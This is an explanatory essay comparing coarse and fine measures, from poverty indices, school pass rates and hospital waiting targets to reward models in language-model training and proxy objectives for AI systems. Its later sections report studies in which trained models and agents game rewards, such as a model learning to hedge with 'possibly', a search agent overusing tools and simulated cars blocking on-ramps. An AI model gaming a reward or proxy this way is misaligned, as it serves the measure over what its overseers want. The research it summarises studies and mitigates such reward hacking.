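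The US Social Security Administration used a different measure, the *poverty gap*, which adds up how far each poor person's income is below the poverty line. It rises when any poor person loses income. But a transfer between two poor people who both stay below the line doesn't affect it, because one person's loss equals the other's gain.

### Measures that reflect the depth of poverty

Foster, Greer and Thorbecke proposed a family of measures in 1984 that includes both the count and the gap. For n people and a poverty line z, the formula is

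poverty = (1/n) × the sum, over everyone with income y below z, of ((z − y)/z)^α.

The fraction (z − y)/z is a person's shortfall as a share of the poverty line. The power α determines how much more a deep shortfall counts than a shallow one. If α is 0, every poor person counts as 1 and the formula gives the share of people who are poor. If α is 1, it gives the average shortfall. If α is 2, it squares each shortfall, so a shortfall of 80% counts 64 times as much as one of 10%.

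Suppose four people have weekly incomes of £20, £60, £90 and £150, and the poverty line is £100. The table shows how several changes affect the measures.

| Change | New incomes (£) | Share poor (α = 0) | Average gap (α = 1) | Squared gap (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20, 60, 90, 150 | 0.75 | 0.325 | 0.203 |
| Poorest person loses £10 | 10, 60, 90, 150 | 0.75 | 0.350 | 0.245 |
| Poorest person gives £10 to the person on £90 | 10, 60, 100, 150 | 0.50 | 0.325 | 0.243 |
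| Government gives £10 to the person on £90 | 20, 60, 100, 150 | 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Government gives £10 to the poorest person | 30, 60, 90, 150 | 0.75 | 0.300 | 0.165 |

The transfer from the poorest person to the person on £90 lowers the share of poor people, leaves the average gap unchanged and raises the squared gap.

The measures also rank the ways of spending the government's £10 differently. The count falls only if the money goes to the person on £90, since £10 does not bring anyone else up to the line. The squared gap falls most if it goes to the poorest person. The average gap falls by the same amount whichever poor person receives it.

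Choosing between plans by the count can do more harm when the budget is larger. An official with £50 can lift the two people nearest the line out of poverty, which leaves the poorest person on £20 and reduces the squared gap to 0.16. Spending the £50 to raise the two lowest incomes to £65 each reduces the squared gap further, to about 0.064, but three people are still poor, so the count shows no benefit.

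Sen's own measure instead weights each person's shortfall by their rank among the poor. If three people are poor, the poorest person's shortfall gets a weight of 3, the next poorest person's gets 2 and the least poor person's gets 1. Each person's contribution therefore depends on how many other poor people are better off. In Foster, Greer and Thorbecke's family of measures, each person's contribution depends only on their own income, so the national figure is the population-weighted average of the regional figures. This makes it easier to see which regions account for a change.

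Choosing α still requires a judgement about how much priority the worst off should get. Suppose two regions of equal size each have two poor people, with shortfalls of 50% and 50% in the first region and 80% and 10% in the second. If α is 1, the first region is poorer, because its shortfalls add up to 1.0 instead of 0.9. If α is 2, the second is poorer, because its squared shortfalls add up to 0.65 instead of 0.50. A graded measure removes the jump at the poverty line, but people who disagree about that priority will still rank some regions differently.

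### Ranking schools before and after they respond

The official in the example changed people's incomes to change the count. A measure that ranks all existing cases correctly can fail once people respond to it in this way.

Suppose the marks in every school follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, and schools differ only in their average mark. The pass rate then ranks schools exactly as the average does, whatever the pass mark. If school A averages 52 and school B averages 50, a pass mark of 50 gives them pass rates of 55% and 50%.

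Suppose that school B gives extra lessons only to pupils with marks between 45 and 50, and gets each of them to exactly 50. These pupils make up 13% of the school, so the pass rate rises to 63%. But the average rises by only about a third of a mark and stays well below school A's, so the pass rate now ranks the schools in the wrong order. A year earlier, pass rates and average marks ranked the schools in the same order because all the schools' curves had the same shape, but the extra lessons changed the shape of school B's.

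An index with correlated components has a similar weakness. A high share of HDI comparisons are robust because health, education and income have moved together. If a government tried to climb the ranking by raising only the component that was cheapest to improve, comparisons with that country could depend much more on the weights.

The No Child Left Behind Act made American schools answerable for the share of their pupils who reached a "proficient" standard in tests. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind By Design*, studied how Chicago schools responded when it was introduced in 2002. They compared fifth-graders who took the state test that year with those who had taken it the year before, when less depended on the results. They matched the two groups by third-grade scores to see which pupils had gained.

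Pupils in the middle of the range gained noticeably in both reading and maths. The weakest pupils, roughly the bottom fifth, did not gain, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. Neal and Schanzenbach found a similar pattern after the district introduced its own testing reforms in 1996. The required standard varied between grades and years, and their results suggest that teachers shifted their attention towards pupils near the new standard when it changed.

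This fits the incentive well, since a pupil far below the standard will probably fail even with extra help, and one far above it will pass without any. But the study compares neighbouring year groups in one city, so something else that changed between those years could have affected the scores. It also infers teachers' attention from test results instead of observing lessons, and higher scores may partly reflect practice for the test.

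Whether the pass rate misjudged the reform depends on which finer measure is used for comparison. Gains in the middle probably raised the average score, so the reform could be called a success on that measure, but someone who cares most about the weakest pupils would see no improvement, even as pass rates rose.

The Shanker Institute's *Resources on Testing and School Accountability* warns that turning scores into pass rates loses a lot of data and can be misleading. The research centre C-SAIL recommends replacing the pass rate with an index that has as many performance levels as possible and giving more weight to pupils' growth than to the level they reach.

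The earlier bound for decision-makers who give each class one fixed value shows why more levels help. Suppose we divide marks from 0 to 100 into ten equal bands and score each band at its midpoint. Each score is then within 5 marks of the true mark, so a school that maximises the index falls at most 10 marks short of its best possible average. With only a pass and a fail, divided at 50 and scored at 25 and 75, the limit on the shortfall is 50 marks. Unlike a correlation in last year's data, this guarantee holds after schools change their behaviour, because it covers every plan they might choose. It assumes that marks remain a good measure of learning, which becomes less likely as schools put more effort into raising them.

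Private firms seem wary of incentives like these. According to a VoxEU article, supporters of school accountability wanted to bring business practices into education while economists were trying to explain why firms rarely tie pay to objective measures of performance.

### A four-hour limit in emergency departments

A cut-off can distort behaviour and still do more good than harm. From 2004, the English health service expected hospitals to admit, transfer or discharge at least 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Like the poverty count, this target does not measure how far someone is beyond the line. If one patient has waited three hours and 50 minutes and another five hours, a hospital improves its figures only by dealing with the first, even if the second is in greater need.

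Gruber, Hoe and Stoye studied the four-hour target in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018). The distribution of waiting times had a spike just before four hours, as hospitals hurried to finish with patients in time. The researchers estimated what the distribution would have been without the target and compared it with the actual one to work out how the target changed patients' treatment. Waits for affected patients fell by about 19 minutes. Doctors also gave more intensive treatment in the emergency department and admitted more people to hospital, which raised costs.

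Hospitals probably made some of those admissions more to meet the target than to help the patient. Yet deaths among affected patients fell by about 14%, and Gruber and colleagues judged the policy cost-effective. They compared patients by severity and hospitals by crowding, and found signs that shorter waits, not the extra admissions, had saved lives. Their estimates depend on how well they reconstructed the waits patients would have had without the target. The estimates also don't show that a four-hour cut-off worked better than a graded measure of waiting would have.

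## Experiments with trained models: coarse rewards against fine ones

Schools and hospitals changed what they did once a measure had consequences for them. Developers rely on the same effect to train language models, because training shifts a model's answers towards whatever scores well. For some questions, a program can check an answer and mark it pass or fail. For most others, developers use a *reward model*, a second trained model that scores answers on a continuous scale. It might give 3.1 and 3.2 to two answers a person would call equally good. Researchers can run the same training once with coarse scores and once with fine ones, then compare the resulting models.

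### How scores change a model

In a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes a batch of answers to each question, often eight. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, give the formula for an answer's *advantage*:

advantage = (score − average score in the batch) ÷ (standard deviation of the scores in the batch).

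A tiny constant in the divisor prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. Scores matter only relative to others in the batch, so adding 10 to every score has no effect and doubling every score has almost none.

Suppose a model writes two right answers, which score 1, and two wrong ones, which score 0. The average and standard deviation of the scores are both 0.5, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. If all four answers are right, they all score 1, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

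Suppose a reward model scores four equally good answers at 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48. The standard deviation is only 0.014, so the advantages are 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. A trivial difference in score has a larger effect here than the difference between right and wrong had in the first batch.

Pass/fail scores have the opposite problem, because they can give every answer in a batch the same score. If each of eight answers has a 5% chance of passing, all eight fail 66% of the time. If each has a 50% chance, all eight get the same score less than 1% of the time.

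### Two properties of a reward model

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, argue that many reward models are *oversensitive*, meaning that they give different scores to equally good answers. They measure two properties:

- *Discriminative ability* is the probability that the better of two unequal answers scores higher.
- *Specificity* is the probability that two equally good answers get the same score.

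Both measures ignore differences in score smaller than a chosen tolerance.

One of their examples is the request to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019. Hsieh Su-wei and Barbora Strýcová won the women's doubles together, so their names are equally good answers. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, gave Hsieh −8.2 and Strýcová −1.7. It gave −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, and −18.8 to Jack Sock, who did not win a title. For six winners and two other players, with a tolerance of 3 points, the model's discriminative ability was 83.3% and its specificity was 25%.

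### Why raw scores fall short

Suppose every answer is either good or bad, and the average scores of the two groups are 1 point apart. Within each group, scores are spread evenly up to half a point either side of the average. Viswanathan and colleagues call this spread noise, but it need not be random. For example, if the reward model always scores confident answers slightly higher, training can raise scores by making answers more confident without making them better.

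Every good answer still scores higher than every bad one. For a tolerance ε between 0 and 1, and two answers chosen at random,

discriminative ability = 1 − ½ε²

specificity = ε(2 − ε).

With no tolerance, raw scores separate every good answer from every bad one but never tie two equal answers, so discriminative ability is 1, specificity is 0 and their average is ½. A larger tolerance produces more ties, including some between good and bad answers. With tolerance ε, the average for raw scores is ½ + ε − ¾ε². It peaks at 5/6 when ε = ⅔, where discriminative ability is 7/9 and specificity is 8/9. A cut-off halfway between the two levels gets 1 on both measures.

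The cut-off is perfect here only because the two levels don't overlap. If the noise instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a point, raw scores would rank a good answer above a bad one 92% of the time and below it 8% of the time. A cut-off halfway between the levels would rank the good answer higher in 71% of pairs, tied in 27% and lower in 2.5%. It would remove most of the reversals but also turn many correct rankings into ties. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the cut-off still has the higher average of the two measures at every tolerance below 1.

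### Merging scores into clusters

In practice nobody knows where the levels are. To estimate them, Viswanathan and colleagues run the reward model on each answer four times, switching off a random 2% of its units each time. The variation between runs indicates how uncertain the score is. They then calculate the probability that the true scores of each pair of answers in a batch differ by less than a set margin. Answers go into the same cluster only if this probability is high enough for every pair in it. They rank the clusters by average raw score and give each one a whole number as its new score. This doesn't require retraining the reward model, and it makes GRPO training about 15% slower.

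In the example of the 401 cups of coffee, a long chain of small differences merged two very different cups. That cannot happen to answers here, because every pair in a cluster must be close. But two almost identical answers can still end up in different clusters. The whole numbers also don't show the size of the gaps, so the next cluster up ranks one step higher whether it is slightly better or far better.

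They tested the method on questions from the public benchmark RewardBench 2 that have several right answers, and compared it with a simple cut-off at each batch's median score. Each cell in the table gives discriminative ability, then specificity, as percentages. The tolerance is a tenth of the spread of scores for each question.

| Reward model | Raw scores | Clusters | Median cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
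| Skywork V1 | 99.2, 42.4 | 97.4, 52.5 | 67.6, 60.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1, 45.2 | 96.0, 50.4 | 67.3, 60.1 |
| GRM | 97.0, 41.4 | 82.6, 78.5 | 66.5, 59.4 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3, 35.4 | 85.4, 56.0 | 65.7, 58.7 |

Clustering raises GRM's specificity from 41.4% to 78.5% but lowers its discriminative ability from 97.0% to 82.6%. GRM's accuracy falls further, from 83.3% to 35.3%, on the benchmark's own measure, which counts a question as correct only if every right answer outscores every wrong one.

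Whether clustering is worthwhile depends on how many pairs of answers really differ in quality. Compared with raw scores, clustering correctly handles 14.4 percentage points fewer of the unequal pairs but 37.1 points more of the equal ones. If the same rates held in training, clustering would handle more pairs correctly overall when fewer than 72% of pairs were unequal. In a batch of eight answers with two levels of quality, at most 16 of the 28 pairs (57%) are unequal, so clustering would do better. With four levels and two answers at each, 24 pairs (86%) are unequal, so raw scores would do better.

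The median cut-off loses much more information because it passes half of the answers no matter how many are good. Even if a reward model ranked the Wimbledon names perfectly, the cut-off would pass only four of the six winners and tie the other two with the players who didn't win. It would separate 8 of the 12 winner and non-winner pairs (67%), which is close to the results in the table.

### A planted preference for hedging

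Viswanathan and colleagues tested whether training exploits small, irrelevant differences in score by deliberately introducing one into their reward models. They trained the reward models on pairs of answers. In 80% or 90% of the pairs, only one answer followed the instructions. In the rest, both were equally correct, but the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". They then used these reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available language model from Meta.

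With raw scores, the model got better at following instructions at first, then got worse. When 20% of the pairs were about hedging, it also began to hedge heavily, and its answer to a riddle about a casino eventually kept repeating "possibly". With clustered scores, the model hedged only a little and continued to follow instructions. Clipping the most extreme scores instead worked well when 10% of the pairs were about hedging but failed badly at 20%.

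The two-level model may explain why the damage came late. When half of the answers are good, the difference between good and bad answers accounts for 75% of the variance in scores, and noise for the rest. That share falls to 57% when seven out of eight answers are good, and to zero when all are. As the trained model improves, it therefore learns more from noise, and the effect of that noise stays large because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

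The experiment favoured clustering because the unwanted preference was weaker than the wanted one. If hedging had changed the scores by more than the margin, hedged and confident answers would have formed separate clusters.

### Twenty-four training comparisons

The main experiment used the four reward models in the table. Viswanathan and colleagues trained the same Llama model on 60,000 prompts, half from instruction-following and maths datasets and half from real conversations with users. They used two strengths of a penalty for drifting from the starting model, ran each version three times and evaluated the trained models on three benchmarks. Of the 24 resulting comparisons between raw and clustered scores, clustering was better by more than one standard deviation in 10, and they counted the other 14 as ties.

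The results on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, show why these totals need care. The model scored 47.2 before training.

| Reward model | Raw, low penalty | Clustered, low penalty | Raw, high penalty | Clustered, high penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
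| ArmoRM | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

Clustering helped most where training on raw scores had made the model worse than at the start. With ArmoRM, and with GRM at the low penalty, clustering reduced the decline but still left the model below 47.2.

With Skywork V2 and the high penalty, clustering lowered the average by 18 points. In one of the three runs, the model collapsed and answered the worked examples in its prompt instead of the actual question. The figures are consistent with two runs near 50 and one near zero. Because the runs varied so much, this comparison counted as a tie. Viswanathan and colleagues saw the same failure with raw scores, so clustering may not have caused it, but three runs per version are too few to tell which method collapses more often.

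All of these results come from one starting model and one training algorithm, GRPO. GRPO magnifies small differences when it divides by the standard deviation, so clustering might help less with an algorithm that doesn't do this.

### Whether quality comes in levels

The case for clustering assumes that true quality has a limited number of levels, so score differences within a level are noise. Viswanathan and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that people can perceive only a limited number of differences between answers. But Luce's example of the coffee drinker showed that limited perception does not by itself sort things into levels.

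If quality varies continuously, two answers almost never have exactly the same quality. There are then almost no equal pairs on which to measure specificity, and merging two scores nearly always discards a real difference. For example, if scores matched true quality perfectly and were spread evenly, a cut-off in the middle would tie half of all pairs for no benefit.

The assumption suits yes-or-no questions, such as whether a player won a title at Wimbledon, better than it suits judging essays, where one can be slightly better than another. The benchmark result can't show whether the assumption holds, because Viswanathan and colleagues treated all the right answers to a question as equally good. If a reward model scored the clearer of two right answers higher, the test would count that as an error.

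### Rewards that barely vary

Merging scores also removes some of the differences a model learns from. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied how the speed of training depends on *reward variance*, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn from the model. They proved that training is slow when this variance is low, however accurately the reward model ranks answers. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

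1 / (reward variance)^⅓,

so cutting the variance to a thousandth raises this minimum time tenfold.

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still give nearly the same score to all the answers that the language model is likely to write. Razin and colleagues proved that training with such a reward can take arbitrarily longer than training with one that gets almost every ranking wrong but scores one good answer far above the rest. The best reward also depends on the language model, because different models are likely to write different answers.

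They tested this by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on several rewards, with ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. One reward ranked all answers exactly as ArmoRM did but had a variance of only 0.111. Training on it raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate rewards, including one that ranked only 66% of pairs of the model's own answers correctly but had a variance of 0.630. Early in training, using a proxy (a stand-in for the true reward) raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall.

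Viswanathan and colleagues reply that variance helps only when it reflects real differences in quality. The two studies disagree partly because they use different fine measures. Razin and colleagues treated ArmoRM's scores as the truth, so even the smallest differences between scores counted as real. In the benchmark test of clustering, ArmoRM scored equally good answers alike only 35% of the time, and the differences in the remaining cases counted as errors.

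Small differences in reward are less of a problem for GRPO than exact ties, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. This largely restores differences that a reward has shrunk, but it can't restore a difference that has become a tie. Razin and colleagues' theorems concern training without this division.

*What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) describes a case in which ties prevented learning. The reward was 1 if an answer matched the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. For several hundred steps no answer matched, so all answers scored 0. The researchers then switched to a score based on how many words an answer shared with the reference. By the fifth step, this reward averaged 0.23 and varied enough for the model to learn from it.

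Ties can also become more common as a model improves. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), which trained a model to answer medical questions, the share of batches in which every answer tied rose from 2.80% in the first pass through the data to 7.73% in the third. By then, 85.2% of these ties were at the maximum score.

### Errors that do no harm

A reward can also misjudge some answers without slowing training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify a reward's errors by their effect on training. In the simplest case they study, the push that training gives to an answer is

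probability of the answer × (its reward − the current average reward).

Two kinds of reward error usually do little harm. Training makes an answer less likely if its reward is below the average, so exactly how low the reward is rarely matters, unless the answer is actually one of the best. An error about an answer that the model almost never writes also matters little, because an answer's effect on training is proportional to its probability.

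Some errors in the reward help training. Suppose the model writes the best answer 1% of the time, a mediocre answer 30% of the time and bad answers otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. Training pushes up each answer in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, which here is −0.44. The push is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.0144 for the best answer and 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372 for the mediocre one, or 26 times as much. Training therefore concentrates on the mediocre answer first and can get stuck there. If a proxy reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer gets a positive push. Shang and colleagues prove that the time this saves can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

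For the same reason, giving a middling reward to a bad but common answer can slow training, even if the best answer still has the highest reward. The more familiar harmful error is to give a bad answer a higher reward than the best one.

They tested a practical version of the problem by training Qwen3-1.7B, another small language model, to write responses that met two conditions, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each condition met, and the other gave a point only if the response met both. When one condition was much easier than the other at the start, the model could learn only the easier one with partial credit but both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the conditions were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work well. In some exceptions, the model learned both conditions quickly with partial credit, while the all-or-nothing reward failed.

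These results show that a reward that ranks all policies correctly can still train a model slowly, and that a hackable reward can train it faster than the true reward. If two rewards rank policies the same way, they favour the same policy, but training may take longer to find it with one than with the other.

Shang and colleagues also used their classification to improve the usual test of reward models, which measures how often a reward model ranks pairs of answers correctly. Their version ignores a wrong ranking if the worse answer still scores below the language model's current average. In experiments with four language models and 13 reward models, it usually predicted which reward models would produce the largest gains better than the usual test did. But the correlation with those gains stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so neither test is a reliable substitute for training and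 evaluating a model.

### Learning from graded feedback

Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers in which a person has marked one as better. Some datasets also grade the difference on a seven-point scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats each grade as a range of differences between the two answers' scores, and fits the scores and the cut-offs between grades together, much as ordered probit does with survey answers.

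Viswanathan and colleagues call such *ordinal* reward models structurally identical to their clustered ones, but the ordinal models apply cut-offs to the gap between two scores, so each answer's own score remains continuous. Two answers count as roughly equal if the gap is small enough, as with the coffee drinker's cups. GRPO would still learn even from a small gap unless someone also merged the scores.

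On one benchmark, the ordinal reward model made 282 errors, compared with 433 for a standard one. Its errors were also 87% smaller on average (0.501 compared with 3.827), measured by how far the worse answer outscored the better one. Some of this difference in size may reflect a smaller scale of scores overall, which GRPO would largely cancel. The evidence is more mixed when the method is compared with earlier ways of using graded feedback, with its best version having the highest average in 7 of 12 combinations of dataset, language model and benchmark.

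Fitting the cut-offs after training worked much less well. The reward model trained together with its cut-offs predicted the exact grade for 29.7% of new pairs, compared with 16.1% for the best model with cut-offs added later. This suggests that a reward model may need graded feedback during training to learn how large the differences in quality are. But Afsharrad and colleagues tested only reward models, so their main results don't show whether a language model trained on these scores would be better.

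### What decides between coarse and fine

The choice between coarse and fine rewards depends mainly on whether a higher fine score within a class usually means a better answer. A developer can check this by having people compare pairs of the model's own answers that get the same coarse score. Merging the class loses useful information if the answer with the higher fine score is usually better, but if it is better only about half the time, the fine scores add mostly noise. The developer also needs to check that the coarse score still varies within most batches.

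*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) combines a coarse reward with a finer one. It uses a checking program to sort maths answers into passes and fails, and a reward model only to rank answers within each group. Failed answers receive scores from −α to α and passed ones from 1 − β to 1 + β, so every pass outscores every fail as long as α + β is less than 1. After training on problems with easily checked answers, a small language model averaged 62.0 on four maths benchmarks with the combined score, compared with 58.3 with the checker alone and 56.4 with the reward model alone.

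Fine scores helped most among the answers marked as fails. Giving fine scores only to these answers raised the average from 59.4 to 61.4 on tests that are easy to check, and from 62.2 to 68.4 on tests that are harder to check. This is probably because some of the fails were correct answers. In a sample of hard-to-check problems, one checking program accepted no wrong answers but rejected 32% of the correct ones. The reward model could give some of these a higher score, whereas the passes contained fewer grading mistakes to correct.

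One more level can be enough if it marks a difference that matters. *ConRub-Med* compared a score that only gave credit for meeting criteria with one that also deducted credit for incorrect content. The second led to better medical answers, averaging 51.51 against 49.26. With the simpler score, a model could gain credit by writing more, even if some of the additions were wrong.

A finer score can also reward the wrong thing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes a search agent rewarded for how much its answers overlapped with the reference answers. The graded score restored the differences in reward that training needed, but the agent began to overuse its tools and its performance collapsed. According to the guide, pass/fail scoring is adequate for tasks with a clear right answer, provided that the model already succeeds some of the time.

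A finer reward can also take more computation. Singh and colleagues tested one that scores several points within a solution by generating continuations from each and counting how many reach the right answer. After the same number of updates, a small model trained this way was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than one trained only on whether its final answers were right. But the continuations made up 91% of all the text generated. When the two models were limited to the same amount of generated text, the one with the finer reward got only 50 updates instead of 584 and ended up 14.3 points less accurate. With equal training time, it was 7.8 points less accurate.

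They got better results by keeping the pass/fail reward and changing the questions. Before each update, they predicted the model's chance of answering each candidate question correctly and trained mostly on those with a chance closest to 50%, because a batch of answers to these is most likely to include both passes and fails. This raised accuracy by 1.7 points in one small model and 0.8 in another for the same amount of generated text.

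## What the results mean for writing a simple AI objective

People who write objectives for AI systems often have no fine measure to test them against. They write something short, such as a goal or a count, and hope that a system pursuing it will do what they want. The earlier proofs and experiments suggest where such objectives fail, and researchers have proposed several ways to limit the damage.

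### Goals as measures with two classes

A goal is a coarse measure with two classes, and the example of the hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas showed that such a measure can misrank plans even when outcomes are certain. Wellman and Doyle therefore define a goal more weakly, as a condition that is never worse to meet than not to meet when everything else stays the same. For having bananas to be a goal in this sense, a monkey with bananas and a bruise only has to be at least as well off as one with the same bruise and no bananas.

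This repair makes goals true but less informative. An agent can't use the repaired goals to decide which of two goals to give up, or whether getting bananas is worth a bruise. A plan that achieves a goal can still lower expected value, because plans usually change other things too.

Some ordinary aims fail even the modest test. Wellman and Doyle describe someone who prefers to wear a raincoat when out in the rain but not otherwise. "Wear a raincoat" is not a goal for this person because the preference depends on something outside the group, which is also why coffee and tea had no common index. The designer could build the condition into the goal ("if you are out in the rain, wear a raincoat"), apply the goal only on rainy outings, or make staying dry the goal, since that is the coat's purpose.

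The result of the test also depends on how the designer describes outcomes. Suppose the designer lists "wearing a coat out of the rain" and "not wearing a coat out of the rain" as separate features. Taking off the coat on a dry day then changes those features too, so it no longer counts as a change with all else equal. That leaves only comparisons in the rain, so "wear a raincoat" passes the test.

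Splitting a goal into subgoals can fail too. Suppose a company wants an agent to copy the data from an old server and then switch the server off. Doing both is worth 3 to the company, and doing neither or only copying is worth 0. Switching off without copying is worth −5 because the company loses its data. An agent that earns a point per subgoal scores higher for switching off alone than for doing nothing. If the agent is rewarded only for completing both steps, switching off alone no longer scores higher when outcomes are certain. But an agent with a 10% chance of completing both steps and a 90% chance of only switching off would still go ahead, even though the expected value to the company is −4.2.

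### Leaving out things that matter

The cleaning robot could sometimes ignore a room safely because cleaning the attic didn't make the kitchen dirtier. Often, though, improving one thing uses up resources that another needs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a robot whose proxy covers only some of the features a person cares about in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

One of the paper's examples is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so in the model the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100.

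Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at about 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Raising them lowers the other two, but at first the total still rises, reaching 20 when all four are at 5. After that, the proxy keeps rising while the total falls. If no amount can go below zero, the process ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each, the other two at zero, and a total of 14.1.

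The loss is limited here because diversity and well-being stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a fixed proxy eventually pushes true value below any level we name, however low, under these assumptions:

- True value rises with every feature, and the proxy rises with every feature it covers.
- Having more of any feature uses up some of a shared limit.
- The robot eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go, or raises it without end.
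- For any level of value, the possible states worth at least that much lie within a bounded region.
- At least one omitted feature can fall far enough.

The assumption about a bounded region is the least obvious. If two features trade off one for one, and a unit of either is always worth the same, the robot could convert one into the other forever without changing the total, so an incomplete proxy would do no harm. But if an amount s of each feature is worth −2⁻ˢ, further gains matter less and further losses matter more. Starting from zero of each, moving three units from the omitted feature to the other then lowers the total from −2 to about −8, and moving ten units lowers it to about −1,024.

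The theorem therefore gives a designer two kinds of omitted features to look for, those that compete with the rewarded features and those with no lower limit. It doesn't show how common they are. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) lists the results' relevance to current real-world settings among the reviewers' concerns.

### Restricting the available plans

A designer can keep a simple objective and rule out the plans on which it fails. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works perfectly when the robot must leave every omitted feature unchanged and the objective gives the true value of the rewarded features with the omitted ones held at their current levels. The objective then equals the true value in every state the robot is allowed to reach.

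In the content example, this restriction would also prevent any improvement. With diversity and well-being fixed at 6.8, revenue and engagement can add up to at most 4, which is already their total. The gain from 17.6 to 20 requires giving up some of the omitted features.

It is also hard to tell a robot to leave alone things that the designer couldn't list. Researchers have tried penalising changes to the world as a whole, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do robustly. Removing a specific power is easier. For example, a designer can prevent an agent from using refunds to buy good ratings by not letting it issue refunds.

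### Staying close to a trusted policy

Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks what they want under ordinary behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) formalise this in *Correlated Proxies*. Their definition takes a *base policy* that the designer already trusts and requires the proxy and the true reward to have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that this policy visits.

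One of their tests simulates a motorway on which a few self-driving cars influence the rest of the traffic. The true reward is short total commuting time, and the proxy is high average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But cars trained only on the proxy learned to block the on-ramps, so that traffic already on the motorway moved fast and everyone else waited indefinitely. Similarly, a higher pass rate stopped being a reliable sign of a higher average mark once schools responded to the pass rate.

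The remedy is to penalise the new policy for visiting states and actions in different proportions from the base policy. To measure the difference, we take each state and action's share of visits, square the change in that share, divide by the old share and add up the results. Call the square root of this total the *distance*. If we measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations of each reward under that policy, then

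true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × distance).

The proxy gain cannot exceed the distance. The formula guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain is more than 60% of the distance when the correlation is 0.8, or more than 92% when it is 0.4. The guarantee also requires the new policy to stay within the states and actions that the base policy sometimes visits.

The table shows median true rewards from four of the tests. In the pandemic task, a policy sets lockdown rules; in the glucose task, it gives insulin to a simulated patient; and in the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes. Higher rewards are better, and the figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

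| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Developers commonly use a penalty on actions for language models. It compares what the two policies do in each state, but not which states they reach. In the glucose task, giving slightly less insulin each time changes the actions only a little, but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

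The penalty on visits prevented disaster in all four tasks, but in the pandemic task, training with it gained only about a ninth as much as training on the true reward. Staying close to a mediocre policy limits improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues also used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength for each task, which a designer without access to that reward couldn't do.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, criticise the guarantee as weak in the worst case. They calculate the lowest true gain that any reward with the given correlation could produce, which is

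r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(distance² − proxy gain²).

They then train the policy to make this as high as possible. The two formulas guarantee an improvement in exactly the same cases, but they can rank policies differently by safety.

| Policy | Proxy gain | Distance | Guarantee from Laidlaw and colleagues | Worst case from Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
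| Large change | 0.80 | 1.05 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

The older guarantee favours the large change, although the small one has the better worst case. In tests on similar tasks, Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case returns and stayed competitive on the true reward.

Policies trained with the older method also sometimes visited states and actions that the base policy never visits, because the network that estimates the distance had received too little training. Neither guarantee applies to those states and actions. More training reduced the problem.

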